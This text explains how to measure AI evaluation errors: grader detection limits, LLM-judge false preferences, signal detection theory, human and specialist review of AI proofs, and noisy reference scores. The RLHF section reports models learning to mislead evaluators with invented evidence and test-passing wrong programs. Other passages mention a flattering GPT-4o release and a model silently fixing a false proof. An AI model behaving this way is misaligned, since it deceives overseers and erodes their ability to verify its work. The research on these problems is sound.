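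The decision threshold is the reading above which the analyst declares a signal. The analyst sets it from blanks, usually so that a blank exceeds it only 5% of the time. The detection limit is the smallest true amount whose reading will reliably exceed this threshold, usually 95% of the time. It has to be higher than the threshold, because a true amount exactly at the threshold would read below it about half the time.

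For rare events, the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of its expected value. Let B be the number of false flags that the evaluator expects if the behaviour never occurs. On a normal curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so:

decision threshold = B + 1.645√B

Now let D be the number of extra flags that real cases produce. The total then averages B + D, and it should fall below the threshold only 5% of the time. This requires:

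D = 1.645√B + 1.645√(B + D)

Solving for D gives:

D = 2.71 + 3.29√B

In the example, B is 100. The threshold is 116.5, so the evaluator needs at least 117 flags to declare the behaviour present. D is 35.6 extra flags. Each real case adds 0.89 flags on average, because the grader flags it 90% of the time and would have flagged a clean transcript in its place 1% of the time. The detection limit is therefore 35.6 / 0.89 = 40 real cases in 10,000, or 0.4%.

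The true rate of 0.1% is a quarter of that limit. Only about 23% of evaluations at this rate would reach the threshold, and the typical result of 109 flags would fall below it. But 109 flags would not show that the behaviour is absent, since a true rate of about 0.3% could also produce a count that low.

Reducing false alarms lowers the detection limit much more than catching the last few real cases does:

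| Hit rate | False-positive rate | Detection limit, 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.36% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.22% |

The last two limits are approximate because the normal curve fits less well when the evaluator expects only ten false flags. Even so, a strict grader that misses 40% of real cases can detect a rarer behaviour than a lenient grader that misses none.

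### Working back to the true rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can estimate the true rate from the flagged share. Write p for the true rate, h for the hit rate, f for the false-positive rate and q for the share of transcripts flagged. Flags come from real cases and from clean transcripts:

q = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Rearranging gives:

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, the flagged share is 1.089%, so the estimate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

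The formula corrects the average result but does not remove random variation. If the evaluator got 95 flags, the estimate would be −0.06%. A rate cannot be negative, so this result is best read as no evidence of the behaviour. Replacing negative estimates with zero is harmless in a single report, but it would push up an average over many evaluations.

The correction also needs a reliable false-positive rate, which requires many blanks (transcripts without the behaviour). *The AI's Poker Face*, the 2026 study of spoken persuasion, had only one or two among its 19 test transcripts, depending on how the lead researcher coded the one transcript that the LLM judge coded differently. If the researcher coded it as non-sycophantic, the judge's false-positive rate was one out of two and its hit rate was 17 out of 17. If the researcher coded it as sycophantic, the false-positive rate was zero out of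 one and the hit rate was 17 out of 18.

Suppose the judge then flagged 80% of a new set of conversations. The first pair of error rates gives a corrected rate of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 60%, and the second gives 0.80 / 0.944 = 85%. A single disputed transcript therefore changes the corrected rate by 25 percentage points.

### How many blanks an evaluation needs

The 0.4% limit assumes that the evaluator knows the false-positive rate exactly, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from blanks (clean transcripts). With 1,000 blanks and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the grader will flag about 10, give or take √10 ≈ 3.2. For 10,000 transcripts, this scales to an uncertainty of about 32 flags, while the real cases add only nine.

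If the grader happened to flag seven of the 1,000 blanks, the evaluator would estimate the false-positive rate at 0.7%. The same 109 flags would then give an estimated true rate of 0.44%. With 13 flagged blanks, the estimated true rate would be −0.24%.

This uncertainty raises the detection limit because we add its square to B under the square root. With 1,000 blanks, the formula becomes D = 2.71 + 3.29√(100 + 32²), or about 112 extra flags.

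| Clean transcripts used to estimate the false-positive rate | Resulting uncertainty in false flags | Detection limit, 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.55% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.42% |
| Rate known exactly | 0 | 0.40% |

With 1,000 blanks, even an unlimited number of ordinary transcripts would lower the detection limit only from 1.3% to 1.2%, because the same error in the false-positive rate applies to every transcript. Similarly, a single judge's preference for one chatbot limits how small a difference a comparison can detect, however many transcripts are judged.

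Evaluators don't need to know the hit rate as precisely when the behaviour is rare. If the evaluator in the example took it to be 80% when it was actually 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

A false-positive rate measured on blanks from one system may not apply to another. If two chatbots never show the behaviour, a grader might still flag 1% of the first one's transcripts and 1.5% of the second one's, perhaps because the second has a warmer manner. An evaluator who corrected both results with the first chatbot's false-positive rate would report that the second shows the behaviour 0.56% of the time. To avoid this error, the evaluator needs blanks from both chatbots.

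### When an evaluation finds no cases

If an evaluation finds a behaviour in none of n transcripts, the behaviour's true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule, known as the rule of three, to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983).

The rule approximates the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. If the true rate is p, each transcript is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so n independent transcripts are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 transcripts contain no cases, the upper limit on the rate is therefore about 0.3%.

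Finding no flags in 1,000 transcripts puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.3% only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only 60% of cases, the limit rises to 0.3% / 0.6 = 0.5%. The hit rate may also be uncertain. A grader that caught nine out of ten known cases could have a true hit rate as low as about 61%, which would put the limit close to 0.5%. If the grader cannot recognise the behaviour at all, finding no cases provides no evidence about how often it occurs.

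A reply that passes the grader may well contain the behaviour. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, researchers reviewed a sample of replies and overturned the verdict on at least a tenth of those that both LLM judges had passed.

Often the grader flags a few transcripts and a human reader dismisses them all. The limit then depends on the hit rates of both. If the grader catches 90% of real cases and the reader recognises 90% of those, the combined hit rate is 81%.

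The rule also requires the transcripts to be independent and typical of the use the claim covers. Ten runs of each of 100 prompts give less information than single runs of 1,000 separate prompts if some prompts provoke the behaviour much more often than others. An evaluator who counts them as 1,000 independent transcripts will set the limit too low.

Small counts are weak evidence for ranking chatbots. Suppose one chatbot shows a behaviour in three of 1,000 transcripts and a second shows it in none of another 1,000. If both had the same true rate, three cases would all come from one chatbot about one time in four.

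Evaluators can also apply the rule to the grader. A grader with no false alarms on 100 blanks could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, which would mean 300 false flags in 10,000 clean transcripts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 blanks with no false alarms.

### Preferences between identical answers

In pairwise grading, the simplest blank test gives the judge two identical answers. The judge should call a tie, so any preference is a false alarm. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. The title refers to the small current that a light detector produces in complete darkness.

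The first version of the paper by Usami and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model from 2024, declared a winner in 66.7% of trials where neither answer was better, while two Qwen2.5 models never did. Llama's rate pooled 40 trials with two empty answers, 40 with answers made only of spaces, and 40 with identical written answers. A revised version reported the three groups separately. All 80 false preferences came from the empty and blank answers, and Llama called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical written answers.

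The 80 calls also provide less evidence than 80 different tests would, because each kind of blank answer reused the same prompt. The first version reported a confidence interval of 58% to 74% for the pooled rate, but the revision no longer presents the result as an estimate for comparisons in general. The fault would still matter in an evaluation where failed connections leave both chatbots with empty replies, since this judge could record a technical failure as a win.

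For the revision, Usami and colleagues took 102 new tasks from RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with better and worse responses. They compared the better response with an exact copy of itself, using two judges and two sets of instructions. The strict instructions told the judge to choose a winner only if the difference in quality was large enough to matter in use. None of the four combinations produced a false preference. The exact upper limit on each one's false-preference rate is 2.89%, close to the 2.94% from the rule of three. When they repeated the test with other judges, one combination produced two false preferences in 102 tasks, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

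Identical answers may be too easy as blanks, the test cases with no real difference to detect. In the first version's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B called a tie on every identical pair but chose a winner 99% of the time when two answers met the same requirements in different words. Some of these preferences may have been reasonable, because different wording can make one answer clearer. Still, an evaluator who tested this judge only on identical pairs would conclude that it rarely sees a difference where none exists, and that conclusion may not hold in real evaluations, which compare answers with different wording.

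### What stricter instructions cost

Qwen2.5-32B, the larger Qwen judge, chose a winner in 25.8% of trials with equally good but differently worded answers. Stricter instructions reduced this to none in 120 trials, but also made the judge miss real differences. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge chose the better answer 94% of the time under the original instructions and 50% under the strict ones. The remaining trials were ties, and it never chose the worse answer. When the answers differed by five requirements, it chose correctly in all 20 trials under both sets of instructions.

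The first version concluded that the instructions had changed only the judge's willingness to declare a winner, not its ability to tell answers apart, a distinction from signal detection theory. Usami and colleagues withdrew this claim in the revision. On the 102 new tasks, neither judge met the team's requirement for choosing the better response under the strict instructions. In a larger study of 485 tasks, the overall results passed, but on tasks that tested precise instruction-following, the judge chose the better response only 37.7% of the time under the strict instructions. In some of these misses, the judge may have been following its instructions correctly, since a response can be slightly better without the difference mattering in use.

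A technical fault can look like the same caution. In a separate run, a model on a local computer wrapped many of its verdicts in formatting marks, and the software reading them rejected those verdicts. Under the neutral instructions, it rejected 166 of 204 verdicts on pairs with a real difference and 22 of 102 on identical pairs. Usami and colleagues recorded the rejected verdicts as invalid and drew no conclusion about the judge. If the software had recorded them as ties, the judge would have looked extremely reluctant to choose. Identical pairs could not have exposed this mistake, because a tie is the correct answer for them.

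Whether strict instructions are worth using depends on what the evaluator wants to find. Suppose Qwen2.5-32B compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 10% of them one answer meets one more requirement than the other. With the first version's error rates, it would pick a winner in about 33% of pairs under the original instructions and 5% under the strict ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true 10% in both cases: (0.327 − 0.258) / (0.94 − 0.258) and 0.05 / 0.50.

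If the error rates were exact, a judge given the original instructions would reliably reveal a difference between the answers only if it occurred in at least 6.9% of pairs. Under the strict instructions the limit would be 0.6%, because a single flag is enough to show a difference when the judge never raises a false alarm.

The second figure is too optimistic. With no false preferences in 120 trials, the false-positive rate could still be 2.5%, which would raise the limit to about 4%. The 120 trials also came from only 60 pairs, each shown in both orders, so the true uncertainty is greater. The strict judge is probably still better for detecting a rare difference, but an evaluator who needs to know which answer is better in each pair would miss half of the small differences.

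## What human evaluators can and cannot perceive

An evaluator who approves a faulty reply may have missed the fault, or may have seen it and thought it too small to report. Stricter instructions can get evaluators to report more of the faults they notice, but do not help them notice faults they lack the knowledge or time to find. Psychologists developed ways to measure noticing and reporting separately, first in experiments with weights and later with faint signals.

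### The just noticeable difference

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare weights to find the smallest difference they could detect. This just noticeable difference was a roughly constant fraction of the weight. It was about one part in 40, or 25 grams in a kilogram, when people lifted the weights, and about one part in 30 when the weights rested on a still hand. The limit therefore depended on how people examined the weights as well as on their senses.

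In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Gustav Fechner built on Weber's law by treating every just noticeable difference as an equal step of sensation. Since each step multiplies the weight by the same factor, he concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

People who compare 1,000 grams with 1,010 pick the heavier weight slightly more than half the time, and their success rate rises gradually as the gap widens. Because perception has no sharp limit, psychologists choose a success rate, commonly 75%, and report the difference at which people reach it.

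Evaluators can borrow this procedure, but Weber's law does not apply because no instrument measures flattery or the quality of an essay the way a balance measures a weight without anyone lifting it. In place of such an instrument, evaluators can use a panel's average score, as Welty and colleagues did in their test with word pairs, or plant a known number of faults, as Usami and colleagues did for LLM judges.

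### Separating ability from strictness

In a simple yes-or-no test, an observer who says "yes" at the slightest hint will report fainter signals than a cautious one and so look more sensitive. In the 1950s Wilson Tanner and John Swets, at the University of Michigan, solved this problem with signal detection theory, which engineers had developed for radar.

In signal detection theory, each reply gives the evaluator an impression of how faulty it is. Faulty replies give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so the bell curves for faulty and sound replies overlap. The evaluator flags every reply whose impression exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the evaluator can tell faulty replies from sound ones. The position of the cut-off measures how strict the evaluator is. Moving it raises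 or lowers both the hit rate and the false-positive rate but doesn't change d′.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard normal curve with that percentage of the area below it. For an evaluator with 80% hits and 30% false alarms, d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37. For one with 60% hits and 13% false alarms, d′ = 0.253 − (−1.126) = 1.38.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
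|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Correct verdicts if half the replies are faulty | 75% | 74% |
| Correct verdicts if a tenth are faulty | 71% | 84% |

Evaluators A and B perceive faults equally well, but B demands more evidence before flagging one. When faults are rare, B still has a much higher share of correct verdicts, because most replies are sound and B flags fewer of them. An employer who dismissed A on this basis would lose an evaluator who could match B if told to flag less.

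Signal detection theory predicts that either evaluator would pick the faulty reply from a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), or about 83% of the time. A 75% success rate, which is often used to define the just noticeable difference, corresponds to a d′ of 0.95.

Estimates of d′ are imprecise in small tests. With 100 faulty and 100 sound replies, evaluator A's 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.75. The formula also assumes that impressions of faulty and sound replies vary equally, and a single pair of rates is not enough to check this. If evaluators also rate their confidence, each confidence level gives its own pair of rates, and researchers can use these pairs together to test the assumption.

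### Expertise, context and practice

Researchers in machine translation found that their conclusions depended on who rated the translations. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that bilingual crowd workers rated the output of its Chinese–English system no differently from professional human translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) attributed that finding to weaknesses in the evaluation, including the choice of raters and the lack of context. For example, a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that the system translated the same name in two different ways within an article.

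In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. The translators ranked the systems very differently from the competition's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers. These systems are now obsolete, but the study led the competition's organisers to use professional error marking to test automatic metrics. In 2024 they adopted Error Span Annotation, a faster method in which annotators highlight errors before giving a score.

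Experience has an even larger effect on how well people can tell who wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked untrained readers to distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The readers did no better than chance. Brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25 for a reader with no bias towards either answer.

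Practised readers can recognise machine text even from newer models, which write more fluently. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people who often used language models for writing and showed them 300 articles, some by people and some by models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on one article. The readers had received no special training, and they did well even when the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" the machine text to disguise it.

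A majority vote makes individual readers look more accurate than they are. Five readers who were each right 93% of the time would together make only about one mistake in 300 by majority vote, if their errors were independent. Even 93% is far above chance. The studies used different texts, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of practice alone. The readers also relied heavily on words typical of AI writing, which change from one generation of models to the next. Being able to recognise a model's style does not mean a reader can tell whether its answer is correct.

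### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Some language models learn from the same evaluators who later judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers, the training can reward whatever made those answers convincing.

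In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which version had produced them. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

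The passage task used two alternative reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general votes on chatbot replies. The study defines a false positive as a wrong output that an evaluator accepts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
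| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The programming results suggest that the rise in false positives came from evaluators getting worse at telling wrong programs from correct ones, rather than simply becoming more lenient. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. Approving a wrong program adds an error, while approving a correct one removes an error, so if correctness stayed about the same, almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. More lenient evaluators would have approved more correct programs as well. If the hit rate stayed constant, d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, fell by about 0.5.

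The students tested the programs from after training slightly more than those from before. But the wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test a student wrote, while wrong ones from after training could pass all three to five tests and were also harder to read. In the passage task, the trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence.

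The evaluators had three minutes to read each passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading a whole passage in that time would require over 1,200 words a minute, so they must have skimmed or searched for relevant parts. The reference answers came from people without a time limit, so the study does not show that careful readers would have been fooled.

As a stand-in for human approval on programming tasks, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead people. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for today's systems.

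A later case at OpenAI points to a similar problem in a widely used product. In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (May 2025), OpenAI reported that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training, which it believed had helped make the model too flattering. Trial users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days. The case supports the idea that training on approval can reward the wrong thing, but it does not confirm the error rates that Wen and colleagues found, because it involved flattery and several simultaneous changes.

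### When only specialists can check an answer

A time limit matters less if somebody can eventually check the answer properly, but in research mathematics only a few people in the world may be able to. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in *First Proof* and kept their own answers encrypted for a short time.

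According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems the organisers tried themselves produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two proofs survived expert review. OpenAI also tried an internal model and, after consulting experts, thought that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, later raising the count to six. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

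Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made the review formal in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruiting 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions.

Two of the rejected solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro show how much the expertise needed to find an error can vary. One cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. A careful non-specialist could have found this error by checking the paper. The other cited a real result but stated that it holds everywhere. It holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows exceptions,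 and the proof depended on that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues note that this error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

The referees also reported that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A reader who takes detail as a sign of a careful proof would therefore judge the proof by its routine steps. This pattern resembles the convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although nobody tested whether training had caused it.

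In October 2026 another 30 experts graded a third batch. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, academic software that calls several models, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Even if the referees made no mistakes, this lead is weak evidence that ProofCouncil is the better system. If it solved every problem that Astra did and two more, the systems differed on only two problems, and with two equally good systems both differences would favour the same one half the time by chance.

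Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld five solutions and solved three problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). That paper also tested its own system on the ten problems, using a language model grader that compared only the results with the published answers and did not review the proofs. Such a check takes little effort, but it cannot detect a flawed proof that reaches the correct answer.

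### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. At First Proof's ratio of referees to solutions, reviewing them would take about 555 specialists roughly two days each, the length of the review meeting for First Proof's second batch. This estimate is probably too low, because First Proof's solutions were short and at least one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

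Some specialists could not follow the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Such complaints mean that the usual check is missing, but they do not show that the results are wrong, since a reader who gives up has not found an error.

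OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further repairs by 10 October and point out that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

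Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other papers a competent person has read closely, or what share of errors those readers would catch. Papers that depend on each other are also harder to check. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release, so a referee would have to check all three.

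About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI-written math papers came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the material, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

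### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

Fatigue and persuasive style do not affect a proof checker, but a person must still decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

Small details can change a statement's meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is true. Someone who used natural numbers where the original problem meant integers could prove a different theorem without warning. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

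Checking a statement is usually far easier than checking a proof. OpenAI's 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that earlier work could not exclude. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistranslation. A specialist has to understand those nine lines and the definitions behind them instead of following all 199 pages.

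A dispute over another OpenAI result shows how a valid proof can fail to solve the intended problem. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, and described this as part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description accepts only if the solver also proves further properties. The five physicists who reviewed the material for OpenAI have since released it with their assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on the same blog, says that the assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The code could pass that check even if the critic is right, because the written claims may fall short of the prize problem.

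A written proof can differ from the version that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have trusted the false version.

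Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, and the closest Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. People can then be confident of the theorem but still need a specialist to check the paper that explains it.

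### Critiques that help people see

Most outputs can't be verified automatically the way a formal proof can, so researchers have tried using language models to point out faults to human evaluators. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than paid reviewers did.

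In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to questions from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. People who could not see the passage answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the passage, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People could therefore easily spot invented quotations, which had helped to mislead Wen and colleagues' evaluators. But the 28-point gain is for people who had no other access to the passage, and readers who could see it would have less to gain.

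Some people object that evaluators who use these methods will adopt the aid's mistakes along with its insights. McAleese and colleagues found that their critic model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they corrected some of its errors but not all.

In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions improving accuracy, since neither figure measures unaided reading. Even so, the most experienced readers still relied on the suggestions,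 though less than inexperienced readers did.

Signal detection theory shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose a person and an aid both have a d′ of 1.37, and the person weighs the two impressions equally:

combined d′ = 1.37 × √[2 / (1 + r)]

Here r is the correlation between the person's errors and the aid's. If the errors are independent, the combined d′ is 1.94. At a false-positive rate of 13%, this raises the hit rate from about 60% to 79%. If the correlation is 0.8, the combined d′ is only 1.44 and the hit rate is about 62%. If the person copies the aid's verdict, the combined d′ equals the aid's.

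An AI aid is most useful when it points to something the person can check independently. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes estimate, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes and gave line numbers in the Lean code that they could inspect. Their request had already named the lemma and said that they suspected a mistranslation, so this does not show that the model would have found the problem unprompted. The Information Age article reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". A reader without the expertise to check that result cannot tell whether the model is right.

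Evaluators can measure how much people rely on an aid by mixing misleading critiques, which either fault sound replies or approve faulty ones, with genuine critiques. A control group judges the same replies without the aid to provide the unaided hit rate and false-positive rate. If the aided group's d′ is higher than the control group's overall but lower on the replies with misleading critiques, the aid helps on average but also leads people into errors they would not have made alone.

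## Errors and disagreement in the reference judgments

To calculate a grader's hit rate, an evaluator must know which replies are faulty. The evaluator learns this from a reference judgment, such as an answer key, an expert's verdict or the consensus of several people. The reference can also be wrong, and a grader that judges the reply correctly is then marked wrong.

### What a noisy reference does to a correlation

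In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how measurement error weakens a correlation. Suppose two sets of scores each consist of true values plus random errors, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The errors do not change how much the two sets rise and fall together, because they cancel on average. But they do spread each set out, and a correlation divides the shared movement by both spreads. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

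observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first set × reliability of second set)

If two abilities correlate at 0.8 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the test scores will correlate at only 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.52. Psychologists call this attenuation.

A perfect grader's scores contain no error and correlate at 1 with the quality it grades. Only the error in the reference is left in the formula:

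highest correlation for a perfect grader = √(reliability of the reference)

A perfect grader would have a correlation of only 0.82 with a reference whose reliability is 0.67, and all of the grader's apparent mistakes would be errors in the reference.

### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that a machine can agree with the average of two human raters' scores more closely than the raters agree with each other, because the average contains less error than either rater's scores. Researchers often treat the agreement between two raters as the most a machine could achieve, which is too low a limit when the reference is their average.

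If real differences between essays account for half the variance in one rater's scores, that rater's reliability is 0.5. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance and raises the reliability to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A grader as noisy as one rater, with the two-rater average | √(0.5 × 0.67) | 0.58 |
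| A perfect grader, with the two-rater average | √0.67 | 0.82 |
| One of the two raters, with the average that includes their own score | 1.5 / √(2 × 1.5) | 0.87 |

The last row is misleading. When a rater's own score is part of the average, the score and the average share some error, so the rater appears to do better than a perfect grader. Evaluators should compare each rater with the average of the others.

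The other three rows match a real case. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, agreement between the two raters averaged 0.50 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. From this, Uto calculates values of 0.58 and 0.82 for the other two comparisons. In simulations, a perfect grader's score came within about 0.01 of the estimated ceiling. One automated scorer, MTAA, reached 0.69, well above the agreement between raters but well below the ceiling of 0.82. Its developers divided the essays into training and test sets differently, so the comparison is approximate.

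### Eighty raters of spoken English

With enough raters, a reference can be almost free of noise even if each rater is unreliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an archive of 140 short speeches in English, each rated by about 80 trained people. For fluency, a single rater had a reliability of 0.371, so error made up 0.629 of the variance. Averaging 80 raters divides the error variance by 80, to about 0.008, so the reliability of the average is 0.371 / (0.371 + 0.008) = 0.979.

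A perfect grader could reach a correlation of √0.979 = 0.99 with the consensus. A typical single rater should reach √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60, and the measured average was 0.62. The correlation between two individual raters was only 0.39.

Uehara's automatic scorer combined timing measures, such as the share of time a speaker spent silent, with a language model's fluency score for the transcript. On the 130 learners' speeches with usable audio, its scores correlated with the raters' consensus at 0.818. When Uehara compared each rater with the consensus of the others, 81% of the raters had a lower correlation than the scorer.

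The scorer thus beat most individuals but fell well short of the consensus. By the same formula, the average of three typical raters should reach 0.79 and the average of four 0.83, so the scorer was about as good as a small panel. The "single-human ceiling" in the paper's title is not really a ceiling. The average of 0.62 is low because some raters agreed very poorly with the rest, while the median rater reached 0.73 and the best reached 0.88, above the scorer.

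A grader can agree with even a very reliable consensus without measuring what the raters were judging. The timing measures alone, which take no account of what a speaker said, correlated at 0.69 with the raters' scores for logicality. Fluent speakers in this archive tended to get high marks for everything else. The correlation with logicality became slightly negative once Uehara controlled for the speaker's overall score.

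### Agreement with an average and agreement between two people

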